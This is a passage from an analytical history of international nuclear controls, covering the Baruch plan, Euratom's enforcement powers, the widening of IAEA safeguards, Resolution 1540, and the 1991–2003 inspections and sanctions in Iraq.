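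The Soviet government objected that Baruch's plan would let the United States keep its monopoly through the transition while the Soviet Union opened its mines to outsiders and stopped its own bomb programme. Most UN members were then friendly to Washington, so a body that decided by majority vote would in effect be American. It could decide how many nuclear plants the Soviet economy was allowed and where to put them. Losing the veto would remove the one protection the Soviet Union had in the Security Council. Stalin's government also had its own reasons for not wanting foreigners to travel around a closed country.

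On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The debate went on until June 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council. By then it had made much progress toward its own bomb. Its first reactor had started up five days before the 1946 vote, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

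Historians disagree about whether the plan could have succeeded. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), doubt that Washington offered it in the hope of a real agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and it's hard to imagine him stopping it for any promise the Americans were likely to make.

In June 1947 the Soviet delegation had proposed instead that countries own their plants and international inspectors visit them periodically. The inspectors' commission would send its recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto would remain. Western governments dismissed this as far too weak. Apart from its ban on everyone's nuclear weapons, the proposal resembled the system that the United States and the Soviet Union built together twenty years later under the NPT.

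### Did controlling the bomb require a world government?

The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons have made a world of fully independent states too dangerous to last. He favors having states bind one another through deep arms control and divide authority over the remaining weapons so that no single ruler could use them. He prefers this to a world state with sole control of the weapons, because such a state could become a despotism that nobody could resist.

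Craig, a historian of the Cold War, is more sympathetic to the idea of a world state. He doubts that promises can permanently restrain great powers when any of them can break its word, and thinks an authority must be strong enough to overpower any member. On this view, Baruch was right that a ban needs enforcement, and the Soviet Union understood what enforcement would mean. Deudney's objection still stands, because that power is what would make the authority dangerous.

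Baruch's Authority would have shown several signs of a tyrannical prohibition. No state could have vetoed a penalty. Only a majority of the member governments could have held the Authority to account, and one superpower led that majority. Baruch also wanted the Authority to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities, so its reach could have grown as science advanced. In the 1940s many people expected atomic energy to become the main source of industrial power, so control over it might have meant control over countries' economic growth.

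The Authority would have had no say over elections, newspapers or the courts, though. The most likely danger was that a group of strong states would dominate the Soviet Union or go to war with it, which is different from a police state over individuals. Nobody can know how the Authority would have behaved, because it never existed, so the episode is better evidence of what powerful states will agree to. The Soviet Union would not submit to an authority it could not veto, and it supported the NPT partly because the treaty did not require it to.

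### Euratom and its powers over companies

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in Rome in March 1957 creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, hoping to build up a shared nuclear industry. They also gave Euratom its own inspectors, who now work for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union.

Euratom inspectors deal with companies directly. Chapter 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who runs a nuclear plant to declare its technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records for the inspectors. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, but doesn't need its consent to that person. Inspectors have access "at all times" to every place, all data and every worker connected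 with the material, so far as their task requires it.

If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an urgent case the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it for approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in.

The Commission can also punish a company. It starts with a warning, and then it can withdraw financial or technical help. After that, it can put the company under an outside administrator, chosen with the national government's agreement, for up to four months. The last and heaviest penalty is to take away the company's nuclear material. If the company appeals to the Court, the penalty is suspended unless the Court orders otherwise.

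Euratom also owns the material. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* makes all special fissile material subject to Euratom safeguards, including plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community". This resembles Lilienthal's Authority, but the next article gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules. A French or German electricity company buys its fuel, burns it and keeps the profit, much as it would if it owned the fuel.

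The Commission has rarely used its penalties. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company at Lingen in West Germany, under administration for four months because the company had shipped enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it, apparently by mistake. The company challenged the penalty, but the Court upheld it in 1993. In 2006 the Commission gave a formal warning to the operator of Sellafield over its accounting for nuclear material.

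Euratom's powers have not always been enough. In November 1968 a ship called the Scheersberg A left Antwerp with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, supposedly bound for Italy. The cargo never arrived, and it probably went to Israel. Euratom's inspectors noticed that it was missing but could not recover it, because their authority covered companies inside the Community and a foreign intelligence service had apparently taken the cargo out to sea. The public did not learn of the affair until 1977.

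### Why Euratom stayed within bounds

Euratom shows that an international body can inspect and punish private firms for decades without becoming tyrannical. So a prohibition can be mild without being enforced through states. But Euratom has other limits, some of them stronger than the IAEA's.

The Court is probably the most important, because it gives companies a neutral judge outside the Commission, which the IAEA does not offer. The treaty also limits the inspectors' powers to the aims of their own chapter, and changing their procedures requires a unanimous vote of the member governments. The system does not cover material set aside for defence. When the Commission took Britain to court over the dismantling of a small naval training reactor in London, the Court ruled in 2005 that the treaty does not apply to military uses.

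Euratom's task is also easier than the IAEA's. It checks that companies use nuclear material for the purposes they have declared, and it does not prohibit anyone from having nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty came into force, without breaking it. A body that had to stop a determined government from arming would have had much more reason to stretch its powers.

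Euratom has no police of its own. Its inspectors can bypass a government and go to the Court, but they depend on the member state's officers to force entry. Members joined voluntarily, and all had elected governments, a free press and domestic courts. Britain left Euratom along with the European Union in 2020, and nobody tried to stop it by force. It set up its own national safeguards system, which the IAEA checks.

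Euratom has had all these limits at once, so its record cannot show which matters most. It does suggest that the state need not stand between an international body and every firm, as long as the firms have a court to protect them and the body has to rely on national police.

A worldwide Euratom would need a court that every government obeyed, including the strongest. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with it.

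## The IAEA's limited mandate and how far it has widened

Euratom's inspectors need a unanimous vote of the member governments to change their procedures. The IAEA's inspectors also depend on governments for any new rights, which may be another reason nuclear controls stayed mild. Governments had a strong motive to loosen the limits on inspection after 1991, when they learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors.

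### What the founding texts allow

The IAEA Statute gives the Agency no general right to inspect countries. Under Article II it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it provides serves no military purpose. Article III lets it check other nuclear work only when the countries involved ask, which is why each non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT has to sign a separate safeguards agreement. The same article forbids the Agency from making its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the Statute.

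Article XII gives inspectors broad rights once a country has agreed to safeguards. They have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material. The Agency can also require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it to prevent stockpiling, though it has never done so. These rights apply only as far as they are relevant to the particular arrangement.

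Governments narrowed the inspectors' rights in 1970 and 1971, when a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model text for safeguards agreements under the NPT. That text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is usually called INFCIRC/153. Its stated aim is the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors need not prove where missing material went.

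Most of the other clauses restrain the inspectors. One repeats the NPT's rule against hampering a country's development, and another lets inspectors ask only for the minimum information they need. They may not pass what they learn to other governments. The agreement exempts uranium mines from safeguards. It also lets a state withdraw material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but the IAEA may not ask for classified details.

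Safeguards agreements and the IAEA Statute are both hard to change. The IAEA and the state must agree on any amendment to a safeguards agreement. An amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all members, or 122 of the present 182. In 1999 members voted to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

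### Complete as well as correct

For about twenty years inspectors concentrated on declared sites, so they could tell whether a declaration was correct but seldom looked for anything it left out. Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that this was only a habit and that the agreements had never limited inspectors to declared sites.

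The Board changed the practice in a series of decisions. In September 1991 it asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material was complete as well as correct. That autumn the Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, proposed that the Board reaffirm the right to special inspections and ask states for the designs of new plants earlier, and the Board agreed in February 1992. A year later it held North Korea to the same standard, after environmental samples showed that the country had reprocessed more fuel than it had admitted (Mayhew 2023, *Proactive or Reactive*).

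Members did not accept every proposal to widen the agency's mandate. The Secretariat dropped a suggestion that it verify certain imports, and a scheme for reporting exports of sensitive equipment was voluntary.

Because no state had signed anything new, critics later argued that the Board had created a power by interpretation. They said its decisions on South Africa and North Korea applied only to those countries, and that the Board had reaffirmed special inspections in a chairman's summary of a meeting, which was not a formal decision. Rockwood replies that both countries had signed essentially the same agreement as everyone else, and that the Board had also dealt with Iraq's and Romania's breaches through chairman's summaries. She adds that the drafters of INFCIRC/153 had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a state reported.

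*Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the legal blog Arms Control Law, contests her history on the grounds that the account she cites says little about what countries other than the United States thought when they negotiated the agreement.

Rockwood has the better argument on the text, though. INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, and the agency could hardly do that by checking only the material the state declares. Hans Blix, then the Director General, compared that approach to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light was better there.

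### The Additional Protocol

The right to look for hidden material was of limited use without access to the places where a government might hide it. In December 1993 the Board approved a two-year programme to find stronger measures, and in February 1995 the Secretariat set out two ways of reading the existing agreements. The broad reading was that an obligation to detect hidden material implied whatever powers the IAEA needed to do so, while the restrictive reading was that the IAEA had only the powers an agreement made explicit.

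Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, follow the argument through the Board's records. Spain favoured a reading close to the broad one and suggested that the Board or the General Conference might simply declare how members understood the agreements. Egypt preferred the restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the agreements would need an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

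The Secretariat turned down the broader power. It told the Board that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, because each was a contract with a state and the IAEA could not interpret it alone. This is some of the best evidence that the mandate itself restrained the Agency, because its officials had just suffered a humiliating failure in Iraq and at least one government was encouraging them to stretch the rules.

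The Secretariat therefore carried out the proposals that it thought the agreements already allowed, such as assessing all the information about a country together instead of plant by plant. The rest went into a new legal instrument, and in June 1996 the Board set up a committee to negotiate it.

The committee worked from a draft by the Secretariat. Its hardest problems concerned private firms and property. Some governments doubted that their constitutions allowed them to make companies that handled no nuclear material report to an international body. The compromise obliged governments to make "every reasonable effort" in such cases. Members also insisted that the Protocol be voluntary, which Mayhew regards as a way of getting it approved.

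Countries without nuclear weapons did not want to bear the new burden while American companies escaped it. According to *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA*, the United States promised during the talks to accept the measures itself, with exceptions for national security. The Board approved the model protocol on 15 May 1997. Hirsch (2004) quotes a Senate report that called the American signature a significant factor in many other countries' early decisions to accept the protocol.

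More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force, but Brazil and Egypt were among those that had not signed one by 2025. A state that signs must report every year on the activities listed in one annex, such as making centrifuge parts, and every three months on exports of the equipment listed in another, according to Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023).

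The Protocol lets the Board, the IAEA's governing body, amend both lists on the advice of an expert group, and four months later the changes bind every state that has a Protocol. This is one place where the Board can add to states' duties without asking each of them. It had not done so when Goodman and Stern wrote, although the lists were by then 26 years old and enrichment technology had advanced.

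### Two proposals in 2005

Members responded very differently to two later proposals. The first concerned the arrangement that suspends most safeguards in countries with little nuclear material. Under its original text, the IAEA could not inspect these countries or even require a first report of what they had, so it could not check that they qualified. The Secretariat explained the problem to the Board in May 2005, offered two solutions and consulted widely. The Board adopted a stricter text in September, but each country still had to accept the change individually. In 2023, 26 countries had yet to do so, and eleven still had not at the end of 2025.

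President George W. Bush made the second proposal a week after A. Q. Khan confessed on television. He wanted a committee of governments "in good standing" with the IAEA to work on strengthening safeguards. The Board created the committee in June 2005 but opened it to every member and barred it from reopening what the Protocol's negotiators had settled. The Secretariat suggested a larger laboratory network, better access to satellite images and more information from governments about suspicious purchases.

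The committee did not agree on any recommendations. Developing countries resisted anything that might cost them money or add to their duties, and Middle Eastern delegates kept raising Israel's nuclear weapons. Mayhew also blames the committee's vague task and the distrust that followed the American invasion of Iraq.

### The state-level concept

The next dispute was about how the IAEA used the powers it already had. Inspectors had followed fixed criteria, so similar plants got the same kind of inspection in every country with the same type of agreement. In 2001 the Secretariat began writing a separate plan for each country that had a Protocol and had satisfied it that no material was hidden. A power station in one of these countries might get one inspection a year instead of four. The IAEA later called this the state-level concept, and in 2010 it announced plans to extend it to every state.

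Russia attacked the idea at the General Conference in 2012. Rockwood found this surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. But other countries shared some of its concerns. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments asked which states the IAEA would treat in this way and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run.

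Russia's ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, explained the objection in Vienna two years later in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014). He argued that the old system carried little risk of interference in matters "unrelated to the nuclear sphere", because the amount of material and the type of plant determined how much inspection a country got. Tailored plans, in his view, depended on officials' judgement, which could be biased. He feared that foreign intelligence services would feed the IAEA allegations and use its inspectors to check them. Russia wanted the Secretariat to disclose where such information came from and defend it openly before the Board.

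Russia had political reasons to weaken a body that was then investigating Iran, but the argument does not depend on them. A rule that treats every enrichment plant alike is hard to abuse, whereas an official who decides which country deserves more attention has discretion, and the accused country may never learn who supplied the evidence. But under the old rule, inspectors repeatedly visited harmless power stations while Iraq built a secret programme elsewhere.

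The General Conference asked for an explanation, found the first one unsatisfactory, and received a much longer one in August 2014 after months of meetings. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) stated that the concept would create no new rights or duties and would not be used to gain the Protocol's powers in countries that had not signed one. It listed the six factors that could shape a country's plan, including the country's nuclear industry and record of cooperation, and described the list as exhaustive.

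The following month the General Conference added that each state must agree to the practical arrangements for any new measures on its territory. Russia did not get the rule it wanted on disclosing sources. It also complained that two of the six factors, the state's cooperation and the IAEA's experience there, were matters of opinion. The Secretariat kept its method but had to justify it publicly to governments that distrusted it.

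### Weapons work without nuclear material

A country can do a good deal of work on a bomb without any uranium or plutonium. Its scientists can model an explosion on computers, test the conventional explosives that compress the core, or develop the device that supplies the first neutrons. The NPT bans this work, but safeguards cover only nuclear material, so the treaty does not clearly give anyone the job of looking for it.

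In 2005 the IAEA told its Board that, without some link to nuclear material, it had limited legal authority to investigate possible nuclear weapons work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, thinks the Agency has been too cautious. FDD (2021) argues that existing agreements let the Agency ask for access to any Iranian sites, staff and documents that might be connected with weapons research. Russia disagrees, and in 2014 it welcomed an assurance that the IAEA's analysis of possible routes to a bomb would concentrate on material. Berdennikov also gave a practical reason, that inspectors who studied warheads might spread the knowledge of how to make them.

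Evidence that a country is designing a warhead gives inspectors a reason to doubt its nuclear material accounts, so they should be able to ask about it, but INFCIRC/153 gives them few means of getting an answer. For Iran, the Security Council supplied the missing authority in resolutions between 2006 and 2010 that ordered the country to cooperate fully with the investigation and ratify its Additional Protocol. Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

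### Resolution 1540

The Council went much further in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every country to pass laws making it a crime for terrorists, smugglers or other private actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also account for and guard the relevant materials and control their borders and exports. Bush had proposed such a resolution in September 2003, and the exposure of Khan's network strengthened the case for it.

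Several governments objected to the method. Countries normally accept new rules by signing a treaty, and the Council normally deals with a particular threat. Here its fifteen members, five of them permanent, were writing general rules with no end date for everybody else. The only clear precedent was a 2001 resolution on the financing of terrorism. India, which was not on the Council, warned that the Council was taking over the role of a legislature. Pakistan, a Council member, made a similar complaint before voting in favour. The lawyer Stefan Talmon titled his 2005 article on the subject *The Security Council as World Legislature*.

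The critics won some changes. The sponsors, at China's insistence, removed a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect cargoes. The final text does not alter any state's rights under the NPT or take over the IAEA's work. It calls for "appropriate effective" laws without prescribing their wording. The committee that follows up can request reports and offer help but cannot punish anyone. Most governments have sent it at least one report, though many have been slow to pass the laws. The Council first gave the committee a two-year term and has since extended it to 2032.

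The objection still has force. States that had refused to join the NPT, including India and Israel, could not refuse the Council's order that every parliament ban a dangerous activity. No obvious legal rule prevents the Council from ordering a ban on another such activity, as long as it finds a threat to peace and no permanent member uses its veto. The mandate's limits in this case depended on which subject the Council chose.

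### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish marines, acting on American intelligence, boarded a ship flying no flag in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them lawfully, and the United States let the ship go. In May 2003 President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to stop and search cargoes that may contain weapons of mass destruction, missiles or the parts for them.

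Eleven countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative, and more than a hundred have since endorsed its principles. It has no treaty, headquarters or budget. It claims no new legal powers, so participants act in their own ports and waters or with the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies. The United States has signed agreements to get that consent quickly from Liberia, Panama and other countries where many ships are registered.

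China and India have stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, and critics worry about the freedom of the seas and about who decides which cargo is suspicious. The Initiative has no board to hear complaints, and governments keep most of its operations secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether it stops the right ships. Participants can agree among themselves to widen its work, without a vote by non-members. It lacks some of the IAEA's accountability, though it has no power over people who aren't moving cargo.

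### Growth within the nuclear field and beyond it

By 2014 the IAEA could look for undeclared material, collect dust samples at many more places, study satellite images and ask about factories that never handled uranium. None of this took it outside the nuclear field. Under its Statute, it does work in hospitals and on farms, helping with cancer treatment and pest control, but governments ask for that help and can do without it.

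The closest thing to an exception is a territorial dispute. In June 2015 Russia objected to a draft IAEA annual report that described Sevastopol, in Crimea, as part of Ukraine (World Nuclear News' *Russia wants IAEA to recognise Crimea's legal status*). The IAEA had taken a side, but it had to know which government was responsible for the nuclear material there, and its position gave it no authority over people who lived in Crimea.

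The Security Council has gone well outside the nuclear field. Resolution 1540 also covers biological and chemical weapons, and a 2017 resolution sanctioning North Korea ordered other countries to send home nearly all North Korean workers. The workers' only connection to the bomb was that their government took much of their pay.

### Consent, money and rivalry

The need for states' consent explains much of the IAEA's restraint. Each state had to sign the Protocol, and even a small correction to the arrangement for countries with little nuclear material took more than twenty years to reach nearly all of them. But from 1991 to 1993 the Board widened what inspectors looked for without any new signatures. States also sign under pressure, as the United Arab Emirates did when it gave up enrichment to get American nuclear technology.

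Tight budgets have limited the number of inspections, but they have also increased officials' discretion by giving the IAEA a reason to extend the state-level concept to more countries. According to Rockwood, a 2005 report to the Board proposed focusing inspections better because demands were rising while the safeguards budget stayed the same. More recently, the budget has roughly kept pace with euro-area prices. The regular safeguards budget for 2026 is 171.4 million euros, about 24% more than the 138.6 million given in an American Nuclear Society fact sheet whose inspection counts match those for 2018.

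Rivalry on the Board fits the timing best. The IAEA gained most of its new authority between 1991 and 1997, when the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Moscow was cooperating with Washington. It gained much less after 2003. The discovery of Khan's network was a shock comparable to Iraq, yet Bush's committee produced nothing, and by 2012 Russia was openly resisting the Secretariat. Hibbs (2020) writes that Washington and Moscow had been drifting apart over verification for about a decade. The stricter text of 2005 fits this pattern less well, since the Board approved it during the same quarrels, but it was a narrow change that mostly affected small countries.

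Comparing the IAEA with the Security Council makes consent look more important. The Additional Protocol took six years to negotiate after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and it is still voluntary. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months after Bush proposed it, and the resolution bound every state at once. The Council's members are rivals too, but once the five permanent members agreed, no other state could refuse.

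## Iraq, 1991 to 2004

In 1991 the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on demands that Iraq could not refuse. Over the next twelve years Iraq faced the harshest inspections and sanctions ever imposed in the name of nonproliferation, and then an invasion and a foreign occupation. Iraq is the most severe test of the claim that nuclear controls have stayed mild.

### A bomb programme next to the inspectors

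Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information.

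Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. Iraq began secret enrichment work at the same centre the following year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Its main method used calutrons, which give uranium atoms an electric charge and send them past a powerful magnet. The magnet bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so lighter and heavier atoms land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then given them up as inefficient, and few people expected anyone to build them again.

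Iraq fed the programme with natural uranium that it had not reported to the IAEA, nearly 400 tonnes in all. It had bought some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from phosphate ore while making fertiliser. At 140 kg for each kilogram of uranium-235, this was enough in theory for:

400,000 kg ÷ 140 ≈ 2,860 kg of uranium-235

2,860 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 114 significant quantities

By the 1991 war, Iraq had enriched only about a kilogram of uranium, none of it close to weapons grade.

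Iraq also planned to build a bomb with the material that inspectors were monitoring. In 1995 it admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but the project aimed to produce a bomb within months. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped it.

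### The compulsory system

An American-led coalition, acting with the Security Council's authority, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April the Council set its terms for a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq accepted three days later, but it had little choice, because it had just lost one war and faced another.

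Iraq had to give up all nuclear weapons work, all chemical and biological weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. It had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA would take possession of any nuclear material usable in weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with the other weapons. Inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM named. The Council also used the ceasefire to guarantee the border with Kuwait, set aside part of Iraq's oil revenue for war damages and order Iraq to honour its foreign debts.

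In August the Council went further and ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity apart from the use of isotopes in fields such as medicine and farming. The NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy no longer applied to Iraq. In October the Council approved plans to monitor the country indefinitely.

The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and found traces of burned records and bombed buildings that Iraqis had stripped of equipment. Some of the wreckage looked newer than the bombing. At Tarmiya, a site that Iraq said made transformers, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for that. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets.

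The next team tried to find the enrichment equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. While officials argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove through village markets to cut it off and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment.

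In September 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence reports searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found documents on the design of a bomb. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials held them in a car park for four days.

The IAEA removed the little plutonium Iraq had made, about six grams, and by early 1994 the last of its highly enriched reactor fuel. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency also supervised the destruction of buildings and equipment at the enrichment sites and at Al Atheer, the main weapons centre.

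### Watching ordinary industry

The inspectors then had to make sure Iraq did not start again. They put cameras in factories, attached tags to machine tools and took samples of air and water. Every six months, Iraq had to declare its dual-use equipment, which had both civilian and military uses. In 1996 the Council approved a system under which exporting countries would also report sales of such goods to Iraq.

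The inspections in Iraq were much wider than ordinary nuclear safeguards, largely because they also covered other weapons. Iraq had made anthrax at Al Hakam, and after 1991 it claimed that the plant existed to produce animal feed and a biological pesticide. The equipment would have suited either use. Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, so inspectors had to look at fermentation tanks, laboratories and vaccine plants. Under the same resolutions, the biological controls therefore reached further into civilian life than the nuclear ones.

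The monitoring also unintentionally gave Iraq a national system for tracking important chemical equipment, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The government could have used that system to move the equipment quickly into weapons production.

### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

Inspectors needed help from foreign governments to find the magnets and the Baghdad documents. UNSCOM also borrowed most of its staff from those governments. By the mid-1990s, UNSCOM was eavesdropping on Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials moved and hid weapons material.

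In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work for its own purposes. The Washington Post added in March that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras, and had used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. American officials said that their cooperation had served the inspections. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an UNSCOM inspector, accused Washington of using the commission to spy on Saddam Hussein.

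It was hard to spy on Iraq's concealment of weapons without also spying on Saddam, because the security services that hid the weapons also guarded him. In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Their targets included those security services. Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years.

Russia's later complaint that intelligence agencies might exploit IAEA inspections therefore had a precedent. Governments with stronger motives and more money had used an international inspection body for a purpose outside its mandate, although the IAEA's mandate did not widen as a result. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and made the inspectors UN employees. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but refused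 to give them information in return.

### The sanctions and the child deaths

The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990 to force it out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 kept most of the ban in place after the Iraqi army left. Food was now exempt, but Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and without oil sales it had little money to buy more. Bombing had also damaged its water, electricity and sewage systems. An Iraqi health ministry analysis in 2003 estimated that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*.

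From late 1996 the UN ran the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on approved goods. The money went into a UN-controlled account, and a committee of Council members could block contracts. Part of the revenue paid for war damage. Foreign diplomats were deciding what more than twenty million Iraqis could import, and Iraqis had no vote on those decisions. This was the closest the Council itself came to general political control of a country.

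The control was far from complete. Saddam stayed in power, and between the early 1990s and 2003 his government raised about $11 billion outside the approved system, mostly through trade agreements with other governments. Ordinary Iraqis had fewer ways to get around the sanctions.

American policy also changed what Iraq could gain by complying. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it official policy to support removing Saddam from power. At least for Washington, the sanctions had changed from a penalty for illegal weapons into a means of deciding who governed Iraq.

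For years the best-known figure for deaths caused by the sanctions was half a million children. In 1999 Unicef, working with the Iraqi government, surveyed 24,000 households in the centre and south of the country. According to the results, deaths of children under five rose from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef's director suggested that 500,000 fewer children would have died if the improvements of the 1980s had continued.

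Dyson and Cetorelli concluded in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that Saddam's government had rigged the survey. The government had supplied the field staff in the areas it controlled, and it wanted the sanctions lifted. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 collected full histories of children's births and deaths from women, and none showed a large, lasting rise in child mortality after 1990. All three estimated child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. The UN revised its estimates in 2009 but did not draw much attention to the correction.

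One objection is that mothers may have left deaths out of the later surveys. The organisers of the 2004 survey thought so and sent interviewers back to every household, but the death rate was still surprisingly low. Other researchers had defended the higher figures. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports their estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths between 1991 and 1998, alongside another group's estimate of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva campaign group GICJ, rejects the reassessment altogether.

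The half-million figure is very probably wrong, because three surveys under different governments are better evidence than one survey that an interested government helped to run. But the sanctions could have killed children without causing a spike in child mortality. The rate kept falling in neighbouring countries, while Iraq made little progress and by 2010–2015 had roughly twice its neighbours' rate. Dyson and Cetorelli mostly blame Saddam's wars and misrule and think the sanctions played a very small part, though they accept that the sanctions greatly reduced imports of food and medicine.

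Opponents of the sanctions cited the false figure for years, and in 2010 the former British prime minister Tony Blair used the survey behind it to argue that the invasion had saved children's lives.

### Resolution 1441

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration treated Iraq as an urgent threat. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and gave the inspectors wider powers than any international inspectors had held before.

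UNMOVIC and the IAEA could enter any building in Iraq immediately, including Saddam's palaces. They could stop all ground and air traffic around a site, fly their own aircraft, seize documents and close factories. Iraq had to give them the names of everyone who had ever worked on its weapons programmes.

Resolution 1441 also let the inspectors interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad, and help the person's family leave too. This was meant to protect scientists who feared that the police would punish their relatives if they talked. But if a scientist refused to go, the inspectors might suspect him of hiding something, and if he went, his government might treat him as a traitor and take revenge on any relatives who stayed behind. The resolution did not require scientists to leave, and Blix said publicly that he would not abduct anyone.

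Scientists at first insisted on taping their interviews and keeping the tapes. By early March 2003 the IAEA had held two recent interviews without a recording or an escort. It also intended to ask for interviews abroad, but the war began before it did.

UNMOVIC carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites between 27 November 2002 and 28 February 2003, all without notice, and 44 of the sites were new to inspectors. Those figures come from its quarterly report, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new. Together the two bodies carried out about eight inspections a day, about as many as the IAEA now carries out worldwide. An IAEA vehicle with radiation detectors covered about 2,000 km in three weeks, visiting military camps, factories and residential areas.

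### The report of 7 March 2003

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as head of the IAEA, reported to the Council on 7 March. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, addressed the main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

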